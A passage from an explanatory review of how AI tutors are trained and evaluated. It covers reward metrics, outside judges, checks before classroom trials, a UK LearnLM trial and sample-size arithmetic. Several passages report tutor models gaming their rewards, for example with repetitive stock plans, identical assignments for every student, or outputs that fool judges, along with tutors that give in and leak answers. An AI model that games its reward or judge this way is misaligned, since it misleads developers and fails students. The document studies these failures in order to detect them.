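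Repetition may not explain the whole drop in ratings. The trained model also described its activities in stock phrases that no longer mentioned the student, and educators never rated the Qwen model before training. The metric was also unrelated to educators' ratings of the original plans (a rank correlation of −0.15), although they gave nearly all of those plans a 4 or 5, which left little variation for any metric to predict. The study is good evidence that a plausible teaching metric can reward bad plans, but it doesn't show when during training the metric and the educators' ratings would diverge.

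### Checks before a classroom trial

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A judge and a simulated student that training didn't use | Tricks that work on only one model | Weaknesses that language models share |
| Counts of teaching moves before and after training | Moves that have vanished or multiplied | Whether a move came at the right moment |
| People reading the highest-scoring dialogues | Tricks that nobody thought to count | Rare faults, and what the student learned |
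| Students who demand the answer | A tutor that gives in | A tutor that withholds too much |
| An unaided test straight after tutoring | Work that the tutor did for the student | Forgetting |
| A test weeks later | Learning that fades | Which part of the tutoring helped |
| A test on new problems | Memorised answers | Skills that the new problems don't need |

An outside judge has to be accurate as well as independent. Macina and colleagues trained EDUARDO with one judge and tested it with another, and also replayed real tutoring sessions with a different simulated student. Their main comparison with human tutors used the reward model from MathTutorBench, which was not used in training. It scored the 9-billion-parameter tutor's replies higher than the human tutors' 82% of the time, up from 38% before training. But the 82% is hard to interpret because *PEARL* found that the same reward model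 did no better than chance at matching teachers' choices between whole dialogues, though it may do better on single replies.

A model can also fool a judge it never trained on. *Checking the Checkers* describes models trained with reasoning judges whose outputs also fooled the gold judge, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. An outside judge also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries twenty reward designs and keeps the one that the outside judge scores highest, the developer is optimising for that judge's score. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even without training the model, when they just picked the highest-scoring of many responses. It therefore makes sense to leave one measure unused until the end.

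Counting a tutor's moves takes little effort and can reveal losses that don't lower any score, such as EDUARDO no longer assigning independent work. Checking each part of a score separately also helps. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested their trained model on 200 new students, the average score rose even though the score for choosing the type of cognitive task fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The model had chosen repeated practice for all 200 students.

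Reviewers should start with the dialogues that the reward scores highest and those on which the training judge and an outside judge disagree most. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types of about equal size: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a loosely related point. A tutoring judge might give full credit for "finds the mistake and asks the student to fix it" when the tutor only found the mistake.

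Readers also need bad examples for comparison. In the activity-planning study, educators hardly agreed with one another about the original plans, but agreed more once the repetitive plans were included. Software can help with the reading. An auditing program described in *Checking the Checkers* flagged all six hacked training runs, though six is a small number, and a useful auditor must also avoid flagging runs that weren't hacked.

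Adak and colleagues distinguish a tutor that leaks answers because it is trying to be helpful from one that gives in when a student presses for them. Giving in may not show up with cooperative simulated students, so testers have to play students who claim the teacher allowed them to see the answer, say they have run out of time, or just keep asking. A tutor that refuses every request would pass this test, so testers should include some students who really need to see a worked solution.

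### How often do researchers test learning?

Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured learning by real students, and just one met the reviewers' strict definition of testing transfer to new material or retention after a delay. The reviewers stress that these are not failure rates, because many of the research teams built a simulated student, a judge or a model of what students know, and never claimed to improve learning.

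A fairer comparison uses the 34 studies that measured some outcome for the learner or the task. Ten of these measured human learning, and still only one tested transfer or retention. The researchers marked unclear cases as absent, so the counts may be slightly low. They note that a careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a weak study of learning, but it can't support the same claim about learning.

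### A test of transfer in UK classrooms

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested transfer with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The students used Eedi, an online maths platform, in their normal lessons for seven weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get written hints and 74 to get tutoring by chat whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

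| Help after a wrong answer | Right on second try at the same question | Right on first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hints by about 26 percentage points on students' second try at the same question, but by less than 5 on the next unit. Some of that drop is expected, because the next unit covers a different topic that builds on the last. Still, a developer who looked only at second tries would greatly overestimate how much of the benefit carries over.

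Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next unit than those tutored by humans, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%, so the result is promising but not settled. The measure was one multiple-choice question answered the same day, which doesn't test lasting learning. About 70% of the LearnLM sessions and 75% of the human ones led to an answer that counted towards this comparison. That difference could be chance, but if LearnLM's sessions discouraged some students from continuing, the comparison would overstate its lead.

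The trial also doesn't show how LearnLM would perform without supervisors. They approved 76.4% of its messages with at most a tiny change and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Of their edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, typically to let a student move on after getting the answer. One tutor described LearnLM trying to "dig a little deeper" with students who already understood and wanted to leave. Without a supervisor, this tendency might have reduced its advantage.

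The same students received both kinds of tutoring, so the trial can't measure the effect of spending months with only one. Some tutors also said they had learned from LearnLM's questions, which may have narrowed the gap between the two. The trial also can't show whether training the model to teach helped, or whether LearnLM had gamed any part of its reward, because it didn't include the model from before that training.

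### What a trial costs

The sample-size formula from the CK-12 section also works for a trial of a finished tutor. The variance is 1 when test scores are measured in standard deviations. The effect in the Taipei trial was about 0.15. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15, a new trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15², or about 700 students per group.

Adjusting for students' earlier test scores makes the trial cheaper. Much of the variation in final scores comes from what students already knew, which has nothing to do with the tutor. If earlier and final scores have a correlation of r, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance, so the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many students per group:

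| Difference to detect | No adjustment | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 131 | 89 | 63 |
| 0.15 | 697 | 523 | 355 | 251 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 4,704 | 3,199 | 2,258 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many students. This is a problem when comparing two versions of a tutor, because their results may differ by much less than the results of having a tutor and having none. The figures also apply only to trials that assign students individually. A trial that assigns whole classes, as the Turkish experiment did, needs more students because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results.

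### Why a trial can't be the reward

A school could manage a trial of this size once or twice for a finished tutor, but training needs scores far more often. Suppose a run has 600 steps and the test comes a month after tutoring. If each step had to wait for the previous step's results, training would take 50 years. Testing the tutor only every 20 steps would still require 30 trials, or 42,000 students at 1,400 per trial.

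A trial also produces one average for each version of the tutor, while training requires a way to tell which conversations went better than others. Using each student's own delayed score wouldn't help much. When two equally large groups differ by 0.15 standard deviations, the choice of tutor explains only about 0.6% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from prior knowledge, other lessons, luck and everything else that affects a test, so a single student's score is almost no evidence of how well one conversation went.

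Much of this noise would average out with enough students. A developer could collect delayed scores from many thousands of them, train a model to predict the scores from the conversations, and use its predictions as a reward that is available within seconds. That reward would probably measure learning better than a thumbs-up does, but it would still be a proxy, so a tutor trained on it would need the same checks.
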